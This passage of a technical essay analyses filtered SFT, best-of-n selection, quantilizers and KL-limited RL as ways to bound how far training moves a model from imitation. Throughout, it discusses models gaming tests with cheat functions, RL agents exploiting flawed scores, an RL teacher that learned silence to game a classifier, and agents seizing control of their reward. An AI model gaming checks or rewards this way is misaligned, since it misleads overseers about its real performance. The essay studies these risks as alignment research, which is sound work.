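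The floor equals the true success rate at the start, when the new model and the reference are identical and every ratio is 1. It loosens as training moves them apart. In the median example, both the floor and the true success rate are 0.32 before training. After SFT, each passing output is 3.125 times as likely as before, so the true success rate is 1, but the floor is only 0.32 × (1 + log 3.125), or about 0.68. SFT can't raise the floor any further, so it stays about a third below the true rate.

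Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the examples during training. Selected outputs get more weight if the model has become more likely to produce them, which brings SFT closer to RL on fresh samples. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,000 curated maths solutions written by a Gemini model. The reweighted version scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. They had no access to the Gemini model's probabilities and used their own starting model as the reference, so the theory applies only loosely to their main experiment.

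Moving closer to RL can also make SFT less stable. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su et al., 2025) studied a related method that weights each example by the probability the model already gives it. Training a Llama 2 model this way on 10,000 medical examples lowered its average score on three medical benchmarks from 31.4 to 29.2, while plain SFT raised it to 33.4. The weights concentrated on fewer and fewer examples as the model drifted from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty to limit the drift raised the score to 42.0.

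The title of Qin and Springenberg's paper claims somewhat more than the bound shows. Maximizing a lower bound on an objective does not necessarily maximize the objective, and the bound also holds when a person wrote the curated examples. The gradient identity is stronger evidence that filtered SFT is RL, but it applies only to data the model has just generated.

Most of this theory is older than language models. In 1997 Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton showed how to do RL by expectation maximization, which alternates between reweighting outcomes and fitting a model to the reweighted data. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal's reward-weighted regression (2007) fits a robot's controller to its own past movements, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. When every reward is 1 or 0, this is the same as SFT on the successes. STaR (2022) and ReST (2023) are forms of expert iteration that apply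 the same pattern to language models.

### Differences that remain

The most obvious difference between filtered SFT and RL is the age of the data. Within a round, SFT keeps training on responses from an earlier version of the model. After some hundreds of steps, the model may be writing new kinds of response that nobody has tested and that the dataset can't correct. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) compares a fixed pool with a method that aims at the same filtered distribution but samples from the updated model. The fixed pool wastes more samples, because the original model fails the check more often, and the model can overfit to the limited number that pass. But RL data are rarely fully up to date either. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that developers often generate responses in parallel with training, so the responses are already slightly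 old when the model learns from them. The difference is therefore a matter of degree, and it disappears if a developer collects new responses after every update.

A single round of SFT also has a stopping point, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the filtered data, including the cheats, in the same proportions. The policy gradient has no such target. In the median example, it raises the honest logit 15 times as fast as the cheat's logit, because honest passes are 15 times as common, so the ratio of honest functions to cheats grows. If the three logits follow the exact policy gradient in tiny steps, honest functions outnumber cheats by about 200 to 1 when the success rate reaches 99%, and the model cheats about 0.5% of the time.

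RL does better than SFT in this example only because the cheat starts out rare. If the model began with cheats at 30% and honest functions at 2%, RL would end with 200 cheats for every honest function, while SFT would still stop at 15. SFT's stopping point keeps the rarer kind of success from becoming even rarer relative to the other, whether it is the cheat or the honest function. The exact figures assume that the three outputs have separate logits. In a real network the outputs share parameters, so training on one also changes the others.

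Sometimes the stopping point plainly hurts performance. Qin and Springenberg consider an agent that chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time and the right one always does. If the data come from choosing at random, the filtered data contain two right pulls for every left pull. SFT copies that ratio, so the agent gets a reward 5/6 of the time, although it could get one every time. Each further round of sampling, filtering and SFT doubles the ratio, so after five rounds the agent pulls the left lever only once in 33 tries. In the median example, repetition doesn't have this effect if every round runs to completion. After the first round, everything the model writes passes, whether it is the cheat or the honest function, so the filter removes nothing and the ratio stays at 15 to 1. If each round instead lasts a single small step, SFT loses the stopping point and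 the protection that comes with it. It then follows the same path as the policy gradient, and the ratio climbs toward 200 to 1.

Some developers limit how far the target can move between rounds. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, avoids drift by restarting every SFT round from the same base checkpoint and training on the verified attempts from all rounds so far. Including the early attempts keeps the model closer to its original behaviour than training on only the newest ones would. *CUA-Master* then switches to RL to get past a plateau in ability.

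One completed round of filtered SFT ends where RL with a very weak KL penalty would end if it ran to its optimum. This follows from an old result that *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), a paper about the kind of model behind most image generators, restates. When the objective is the reward minus α times the KL divergence from the starting model, sampling from the starting model and keeping every pass, but each failure only with probability e^(−1/α), produces samples from the optimal solution. At α = 0.2, this keeps about one failure in 150. As α approaches zero, so does the fraction of failures kept, and the procedure becomes an ordinary outcome filter.

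### Learning from failures, and from parts of outputs

Filtered SFT never trains on a failed output. In the median example the failure's logit still falls, but only because the three probabilities must add up to 1. With fresh samples, ignoring failures makes no difference on average. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 ignores them too, and subtracting the average reward, which gives failures a negative advantage, changes the noise in the update but not its average direction.

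Deleting failed outputs makes a difference when the samples are old. Training on passing outputs can end once the model matches them perfectly, but training that lowers the probability of a failed output has no natural end. Le Roux and colleagues show that it can keep pushing that probability toward zero until it damages the rest of the model. They trained a Llama 3 model on school maths problems with increasingly outdated data, and its accuracy dropped substantially under plain REINFORCE. SFT stays stable because it deletes the failures, but the model stays closer to its data and needs new samples sooner, and hard problems may have very few passes to learn from.

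Experiments give mixed results on how much this reduces a model's ability. *Agent Q* (2024), which trained agents to carry out tasks on websites, reports that filtered SFT tends to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, a method that trains only on positively rewarded samples, is competitive with GRPO and with PPO, an older RL algorithm. The paper attributes most of GRPO's advantage to discarding prompts on which every response failed. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes RAFT as sampling new responses for each batch of prompts. This makes its rounds very short, which may partly explain why it is competitive.

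On a fixed dataset, filtered SFT can perform much worse than RL. Qin and Springenberg tested it on recorded movements of a simulated two-legged walker. When the recordings were of mixed quality, SFT on the best tenth scored 58.8, while the best RL method on the same recordings scored 81.8. With expert recordings, SFT scored 109.1 and the best RL method scored 110.1. The RL methods had no new data either, so the gap on the mixed recordings must come from how they used the scores and the poorer attempts.

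Filtered SFT also gives credit to whole outputs. If a passing median function contains leftover debugging code, SFT raises the probability of the debugging code too. Shorter rounds don't change this, but much of current RL works the same way. GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO, however, usually trains a second network to estimate how well a partial response will turn out, so it can credit some steps more than others.

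### Unselected outputs and human demonstrations

Without a filter the connection to success disappears. If a model trains on everything it writes, the average SFT step is:

sum over all y of P(y | x) × ∇log P(y | x) = ∇(sum over all y of P(y | x)) = ∇1 = 0

In the median example, the data would contain 30% honest functions, 2% cheats and 68% failures. The model already produces them in those proportions, so it has nothing to learn. It can still change by chance, because a sample of 100 outputs has about a 13% chance of containing no cheats, and SFT on such a sample would teach the model to stop cheating. The sampling settings can also change it, because developers often use settings that favour likely outputs. If the settings square the three probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, failures rise from 68% of the data to about 84%, and SFT makes the model fail more often. Neither effect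 depends on which outputs pass the tests.

Ordinary SFT on human text can also be written as RL. Davis and Recht describe an impractical way to do it, in which the model keeps sampling until it produces the demonstrator's exact response and trains on that. Zhu and colleagues give the corresponding reward, which is 1/P(y | x) for reproducing the demonstration word for word and 0 for anything else. If every method that can be written as RL were dangerous, imitating humans would be dangerous too.

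The more important difference is which responses earn the reward. With a human demonstration, only that person's response does, whereas with an outcome filter, any response that passes does.

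## How far selection can move a model from its starting point

An outcome filter can only keep responses the model already writes. SFT on those responses initially moves the model in the direction of the policy gradient, but a completed round can increase the probability of any behaviour only by a limited factor. RL without a penalty has no such limit. This limit is the best formal reason to think that imitating selected outputs keeps some of the safety of ordinary imitation.

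### The limit after one round

Suppose a share s of a model's responses to a prompt pass the filter. Deleting the failures makes each passing response 1/s times as common in what remains. If the new model reproduces the filtered data exactly, then for every response y:

P_new(y) ≤ P_old(y)/s

The same limit holds for any event, such as "the program deletes a file", because the probability of an event is a sum over responses. In the median example, 32% of the programs pass, so nothing can become more than 3.125 times as likely. The probability of gaming the tests reaches that limit, rising from 2% to 6.25%. An act with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most about three in a million, and anything the old model never does keeps a probability of zero. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is exactly log(1/s), or 1.14 nats here (nats are the units when the logarithm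 is natural).

In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of the smaller model's attempts qualified, so training on all of them could have made any kind of attempt at most 3.2 times as common. That is a small change compared with what RL could do. But the limit is loosest on the hardest prompts. If only 1% of responses pass, those responses become 100 times as likely.

Best-of-n selection has a similar limit. A response can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with probability at most n times its probability in a single draw. So best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely. The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample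 is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, so the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound. Any pass/fail score behaves this way, because extra draws can't move the model beyond the filter's divergence of log(1/s). The formula is nearly exact when the scores are fine-grained and the model hardly ever writes the same response twice.

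The limit on probability ratios is much more useful for safety than the limit on KL divergence. KL is an average, so a model can stay within a KL limit even if one rare event becomes far more likely. If we know only that a new model is within 1.84 nats of the old one, an act that the old model performed once in a million attempts could now have a probability of about 16.5%. If we know that the new model came from best-of-16, the probability is at most 16 in a million. RL with a KL penalty controls only the average, so an RL model and a filtered model can be equally far from their starting points in KL but have very different limits on how likely a rare act can become.

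### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting an agent in this way on purpose. Her 2016 paper describes a quantilizer, an agent that ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top few per cent of a base distribution. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes the work, an agent that picks from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. This limit applies to any harm that the score leaves out, even if the designer doesn't know what it is.

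A quantilizer ranks a model's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q, so it can make any output at most 1/q times as likely as it was before. A pass/fail filter is a quantilizer with q equal to the success rate. Best-of-n sampling can make any output at most n times as likely, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. If the harm is unknown, it might all come from a single action, so the guarantee has to cap each action's probability separately. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score under these caps by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the caps allow.

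The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base distribution. If ordinary actions carry a large expected harm offset by an equally large expected benefit, a quantilizer can multiply the harm without keeping the benefit. The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer chooses repeatedly. Suppose a model writes a 20-message conversation and a developer keeps the best of 10 candidates for each message. Each message becomes at most 10 times as likely, but a particular sequence of messages could become 10²⁰ times as likely. If the developer instead keeps the best of 10 whole conversations, the sequence becomes at most 10 times as likely. So filtering an agent's complete attempts gives a much better guarantee about those attempts than selecting each step.

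*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea by training small networks, the quantilizers, to imitate the highest-scoring recordings of people playing three simple games. In each game, the score differed from what the designer wanted. For example, a simulated one-legged hopper was supposed to travel forward but scored points for leaning forward. RL agents exploited the flawed scores in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers by the designer's standard. Compared with plain imitation of all the recordings, imitating the top 1% was substantially better in the hopper game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including a pinball game for which the theory did provide a guarantee.

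### The limit wears out over rounds

If a developer repeats the selection, the limits from each round multiply. Five rounds of best-of-16 could raise an event's probability by a factor of up to 16⁵, or 1,048,576, so an event that began at one in a million could become common.

Such an event can come close to the limit. Suppose the developer uses the same score in every round and the model matches the selected data each time. Each response in the second round is then like the best of 16 original responses, so the best of 16 of them is like the best of 256 originals. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576. The table shows the probability after each round of an act that starts at one in a million and always gets the highest score.

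| Rounds of best-of-16 | Largest possible factor | Probability of the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 16 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65% |

The developer draws only 80 responses per prompt over the five rounds, whereas picking the best of a million directly would take a million draws. This efficiency makes expert iteration useful but also quickly weakens the guarantee.

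With a finite dataset, a rare act usually disappears in the first round. If the developer draws 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, an act with a probability of one in a million has about a 15% chance of appearing. But if it appears and is selected, it makes up one in 10,000 of the selected responses, 100 times its original rate. The factor of 16 is therefore an average over possible datasets, and a particular dataset can exceed it.

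More selection can also make outputs worse by the developer's own standards. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-n outputs has at most one turning point as n grows. With a flawed score, quality may rise and then fall, as selection increasingly favours outputs whose scores are too high. A developer who gets good results from one round at n = 16 could pass the peak by running a second, since two rounds are equivalent to n = 256.

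### Fixed filters, rising standards and new tasks

This multiplication doesn't apply to a fixed pass/fail filter, because the filter has nothing left to remove after one completed round. In the median example, the total factor is 3.125 after both five and 500 rounds.

The allowed factor starts multiplying again if the standard rises between rounds. Suppose the developer first keeps the median functions that pass the tests, then twice trains on the fastest tenth of the newest model's functions. The allowed factor is 3.125 × 10 × 10, or about 312, which is one divided by the share of the original model's functions that would have survived all three selections. A graded score has the same effect even if nobody decides to raise the standard, because best-of-n keeps selecting the higher-scoring responses until all the responses score the same.

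New tasks are harder to analyse because the limit applies to one set of prompts at a time. Suppose a developer moves the model through ten levels of difficulty, and a quarter of its attempts pass at each level. If a habit helps the model pass at every level and carries over fully from each level to the next, it can become four times as common at each level. Over ten levels, it can become 4¹⁰ times as common, which is again 1,048,576. The habit might be good, such as checking edge cases, or bad, such as looking for the test file.

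*CUA-Master* restarts from the original checkpoint, but this doesn't by itself reset the number of rounds of selection behind the model. If a model from the fifth round wrote the training data, a fresh copy of the original model that learns to match the data ends up behaving like the fifth-round model.

### Retraining on outputs that people prefer

Sometimes people do the selecting instead of a program, and they select less strictly. Image generators often show a user four pictures, and the one the user picks may end up in a later model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if developers repeatedly retrain on such picks. In the paper's setup, the user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is a reward that measures how much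 people like that output. The next model then learns to match the picks.

One round makes no output more than K times as likely, as in best-of-n. If K is very large, a round simply multiplies the probability of each output by exp(r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. After t rounds:

P_t(y) ∝ P_0(y) × exp(t × r(y))

After t rounds of picking outputs and retraining on them, the model's distribution is the optimum of RL with a KL penalty whose multiplier is 1/t. Five rounds therefore lead to the same model as RL with a multiplier of 0.2, and further rounds are equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each training step only imitates the picked outputs, without using the reward as a number or including a penalty.

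Suppose that in the median example every pass earns a reward of 1 and every failure earns 0. Each round multiplies the odds of passing by e, so after five rounds the model passes 98.6% of the time, and honest functions still outnumber cheats by 15 to 1. Repeated soft selection thus approaches the result of one round with a strict filter. If people like the cheats slightly more and give them a reward of 1.1, the ratio of cheats to honest functions grows by about 10% each round, and the cheats catch up after 27 rounds.

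Ferbach and colleagues prove that this process continues until every output has the highest reward the starting model could reach. They also show the loss of variety in a small image generator trained on ten classes of pictures. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 through simulated choices. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator was making almost nothing but aeroplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classes still became increasingly unequal because the classifier is more confident about some of them.

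### What real data changes

Mixing original data into every round can limit how far the model drifts. Let f be the share of curated outputs in each round's training data, with the rest coming from a fixed reference such as human-made data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if f is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds log[(1 − f)/(1 − fK)], however many rounds there are. The same reasoning limits the probability ratio, so with K = 16 and 5% curated data, no event ever becomes more than 4.75 times as likely as in the reference.

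Few pipelines for reasoning models come close to meeting this condition. With K = 16, the guarantee requires less than 6.25% of the data to be curated, while selected model outputs made up about three quarters of DeepSeek-R1's second SFT dataset. But the condition may be stricter than necessary. When Ferbach and colleagues used curated samples for a third of the image generator's training data, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose before levelling off. The theorem covers a one-third share only if people choose between two images at a time.

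Real data helps less if some of the selection is wrong. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If their choices correlate positively with what ordinary users like, the rival's model still improves. If the correlation is negative, the model may drift away from what users want, even with real data added. This result doesn't depend on motive, so a grader that prefers bad outputs by mistake would do the same damage.

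Models also train on other models' outputs, as when NVIDIA trained on solutions from an OpenAI model. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and the other's. With enough real data, both settle at a stable point. But curating more of one model's data can make that model worse by its own users' standards in the long run, because the curation also changes the other model, whose outputs the first model then trains on. In the single-model theory, more curation always helps. The proof of stability assumes a simpler kind of loss function than neural networks have, but the same reversal appeared in experiments without that assumption.

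### Closeness to a learned imitator

All of these limits compare a new model with its starting point, but the argument that imitating humans is safe depends on how the model compares with humans. The starting point is usually a network that has learned to imitate humans imperfectly. Cohen and colleagues show in their 2025 paper on KL penalties that staying close to such an imitator can be very different from staying close to the people it imitates.

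KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be very far from each other. Suppose a group of programmers never delete a failing test, and an imitator deletes one once in every thousand attempts. The KL divergence of the programmers from the imitator is only about 0.001. An RL agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the programmers, because it sometimes deletes a failing test and they never do. Training an imitator makes the programmers' divergence from the imitator small, but it doesn't control the agent's divergence from the programmers.

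The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about its demonstrators and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. For any goal and any kind of event that has never happened before, once the event happens, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible score on the goal while staying within a small total KL divergence of the imitator. The KL divergence needed is roughly proportional to the length of a program that specifies the goal, the event and the target score. It doesn't depend on how long the agent keeps acting or how safely the demonstrators behaved.

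The proof turns on hypotheses that the data can't rule out:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and build a second one that agrees with it until some new event, such as the first day of 2031, and pursues the goal from then on.
2. The second hypothesis needs only a little more code. If it needs 20 more bits, its initial weight is 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, or about one in a million.
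3. Before 2031 the two make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weights.
4. When 2031 comes, an RL agent can start pursuing the goal. It pays a KL cost of at most about 14 nats, nearly all of it at the switch, because the imitator then takes the agent's actions as evidence for the second hypothesis and expects more of the same.

Collecting more human data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result is alarming if a near-perfect score requires dangerous behaviour, for example because the agent can score that well only by seizing control of its own reward.

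The factor of 2²⁰ in this example equals 16⁵, the factor that five rounds of best-of-16 allow. Selection can therefore also bring out a hypothesis to which the imitator assigns a million times less probability than to ordinary human behaviour, if the score rewards it and it appears in the samples.

Real networks are not ideal Bayesians, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an RL agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent received a higher reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the unmodified model to either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

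The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5, which was evidently better than the agent could expect from conversation. Most of the KL divergence from the unmodified model came in the first few replies. After that, the unmodified model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no KL. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the unmodified model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Longer conversations with the same total KL limit have a lower KL per token, but the share of empty replies did not fall, and for the 20-nat agent it rose, so KL per token can be small without the behaviour being any better.

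A behaviour that an agent can adopt every time by moving 10 nats from the unmodified model has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under that model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. One round of best-of-16 selection limits this problem fairly well, keeping the probability of such a behaviour below 1 in 1,300, but four rounds could raise it to about 95%.

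The experiment shows that an imitator gives simple, inhuman behaviour enough probability for RL to exploit. This supports only part of the theory, because the experiment doesn't show that the highest-scoring policies are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a silent teacher is far less serious than a catastrophe.

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to measure KL divergence from the cautious imitator of the 2022 theorem. Under that theorem's assumptions, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to do something, so any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The same inequality would also limit the effect of selection. If a share s of the cautious imitator's outputs passed a filter, no output would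 become more than 1/s times as likely as it is under the human demonstrator.

Nobody knows how to build a practical version. The agent must sometimes refuse to act or ask a person for help, and the constraint may limit useful superhuman abilities as well as dangerous ones. Several networks trained side by side might approximate the set of leading hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

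### Trained models don't match their data exactly

The limits on selection all apply to the selected data, and they hold for the trained model only if it fits those data exactly. Ferbach and colleagues assume that each new model can represent any distribution and learns it perfectly. Carey points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution the guarantee covers and learns from a sample of the demonstrations, not the full base distribution.

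A tiny error is enough to break the limit, because rare events barely affect the average loss that SFT minimizes. If a model's average loss per response is 0.01 nats above the minimum, the model could be putting 1% of its probability on responses that the filter would always reject. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that excess is only 0.00001 nats per token. In the calculation for the median example, an act that started with a probability of one in a million stayed below about three in a million. With this error, its probability could reach one in a hundred.

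The limit doesn't apply to prompts outside the training set. SFT changes parameters that the model uses for all prompts, so a filter on median functions doesn't guarantee anything about how the model will answer a medical question. A developer who wants to rely on the limit has to check the trained model itself. To be 95% confident that an act happens in fewer than three in a million responses, they would need to sample about a million responses and find no instance of it.

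## Whether ability stays near the human level

The argument for imitating humans depends largely on ability staying near the human level, because a system's goals matter less if it can't do much more than people can. But imitation doesn't always keep ability near that level. In 2017 a Go program from DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, far surpassed the best human players, and the part of it that proposes moves had learned by imitation.

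### A network that copies its own search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) describe the program, AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Its neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for every possible move and a value, which is an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random parameters and sees no human games. It improves by repeating a loop:

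1. In each position, a search runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, choosing moves that have led to good values so far or that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried.
2. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of every move on the way there.
3. The search counts how often it visited each move and turns the counts into probabilities. The program draws its actual move from these.
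4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network to copy the search's probabilities and to predict the winner. The new network then guides the next searches.

The loss in step 5 is:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves a of π(a) × log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of that result, π(a) is the search's probability for a move, and p(a) is the network's. The last term only keeps the parameters θ small. The middle term is the SFT loss, with a set of probabilities as the target instead of a single text. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 2%, but 1,120 of the 1,600 simulations go through it because the positions that follow look good. Training then moves the network's probability towards a target of 70%.

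The demonstrator here is the network combined with search, which plays better than the network alone. This is why the loop also serves as a model for amplification. The network improves by copying the search, and the better network makes the next search stronger, so the demonstrator remains the stronger player.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 online games it played against the strongest professionals. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied the same loss function to other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. In 100 games of chess against the champion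 program Stockfish, their program, AlphaZero, won 28 and drew 72. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8.

Both papers reasonably call this method reinforcement learning. The network learns to estimate a position's value from who won each game, and those estimates guide the search. If a kind of position tends to lead to wins, the network learns to rate it highly, the search visits it more often, and the network learns to copy those visits. The loop as a whole therefore optimizes for winning, even though the part that proposes moves never receives a reward directly.

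AlphaGo Zero is superhuman only when its network and search work together. The larger version reached an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Its network alone, always playing the move it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an early version that had beaten the European champion. The network, trained to imitate the moves the search chose, never played as well as the two combined, but it went from random play to about AlphaGo Fan's level without any human examples.

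Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both networks learned their moves by imitation, so the human demonstrators limited the first network's strength.

### Averaging out many people's mistakes

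An imitator can also surpass its demonstrators without any search. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with models that learned chess from the written moves of human games on the website Lichess, without seeing a board or the rules. Three models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data, but the third did not surpass the best players in its data.

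The result depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator then performs exactly as well as its demonstrators on average, so it can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near zero, the model nearly always picks its most likely output, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

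A model that imitates several players can outperform all of them if their mistakes differ, because sampling at low temperature works like a vote. Suppose one player knows openings, another knows endgames, and each moves at random in the other's phase. In a position with ten legal moves, one of them correct, a model that learns equally from both gives the correct move a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. Low temperature favors the most probable move, so the model plays both phases correctly.

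The vote fails if people share a mistake. In the median example, 30% of the programs are honest functions that pass and 68% fail. If the failures come from hundreds of different bugs, the honest function is the most common output, and a model at low temperature always writes it. If 40% of all the programs contain the same bug, the model always writes that bug instead.

This probably explains why the third chess model didn't surpass its data. In common positions, moves varied less in games by players rated up to 1500 than in games by weaker players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The benefit of lowering the temperature came from a minority of positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average,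 but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where a person is likely to blunder.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can exceed its sources: removing their errors, drawing on whichever source is good at the task, and generalizing beyond what any source could do. The chess results are evidence for the first. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues warn that they found no sign of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. A model that made no careless mistakes and knew every specialist's field would still be more capable than any one person, but averaging alone gives little reason to expect a leap like AlphaGo Zero's.

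### Checking is often easier than writing

Selection can produce better results than averaging because it can keep a rare answer, as long as there is a way to recognize that the answer is better. If one programmer in a hundred finds an unusually fast way to compute a median, a majority vote discards it, but a filter that times the programs keeps it.

Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Yudkowsky's example of prime numbers is an extreme case, since you can check the factors by multiplying them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to explain why RL works better than it seemingly should.

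Swamy and colleagues experimented with models that summarize text, using pairs of summaries in which people had marked the one they preferred. Offline training trains the summarizer directly on these comparisons. Online training first uses them to train a reward model that predicts people's preferences. The summarizer then writes 25 new summaries of each text, the reward model ranks them, and the summarizer trains on the best and worst. Because the reward model learns from the same comparisons, the extra stage adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, both methods should lead to the same model. In their experiments, however, online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge.

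They tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of texts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that online training helps simply by providing more samples. The best-supported explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can therefore learn to judge well from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write well, and the second stage only has to find summaries that the judge scores highly.

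This explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and it did in two tests:

- When the summaries were only two words long, online training gained about 1 percentage point at most.
- When the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training gained nothing. A judge would have to know that summary to apply the score, and a model that knew it could simply write it out.

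Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the summarizer picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the summarizer. All of this evidence comes from summarization, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

If the explanation is right, the checker limits how much selection can improve a model. A model that imitates human text has little pressure to write better than the people it imitates, but selection keeps rewarding improvement for as long as the checker can distinguish better outputs from worse ones. Even with human judges, this limit is above what those people can write, since people can recognize a good proof or a funny joke that they couldn't have written. When the checker is the rules of Go, the limit does not depend on human ability.

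A high ceiling on ability doesn't mean a model will reach it. Multiplying the proposed factors of a 600-digit number shows with certainty whether they are correct, but a model that never samples the right factors has no correct answers to train on.

### Does training on successes add ability?

A filter can only keep what the model writes, so we might expect selection to make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL currently has this effect. They measure ability with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% success rate therefore gives an expected pass@256 of about 92%.

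Models trained with RL did better than their base models when k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at k = 128. In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

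Both can happen. For example, suppose RL raises a model's success rate on problem A from 10% to 90% and lowers it on problem B from 1% to 0%.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on B | 1% | 0% |
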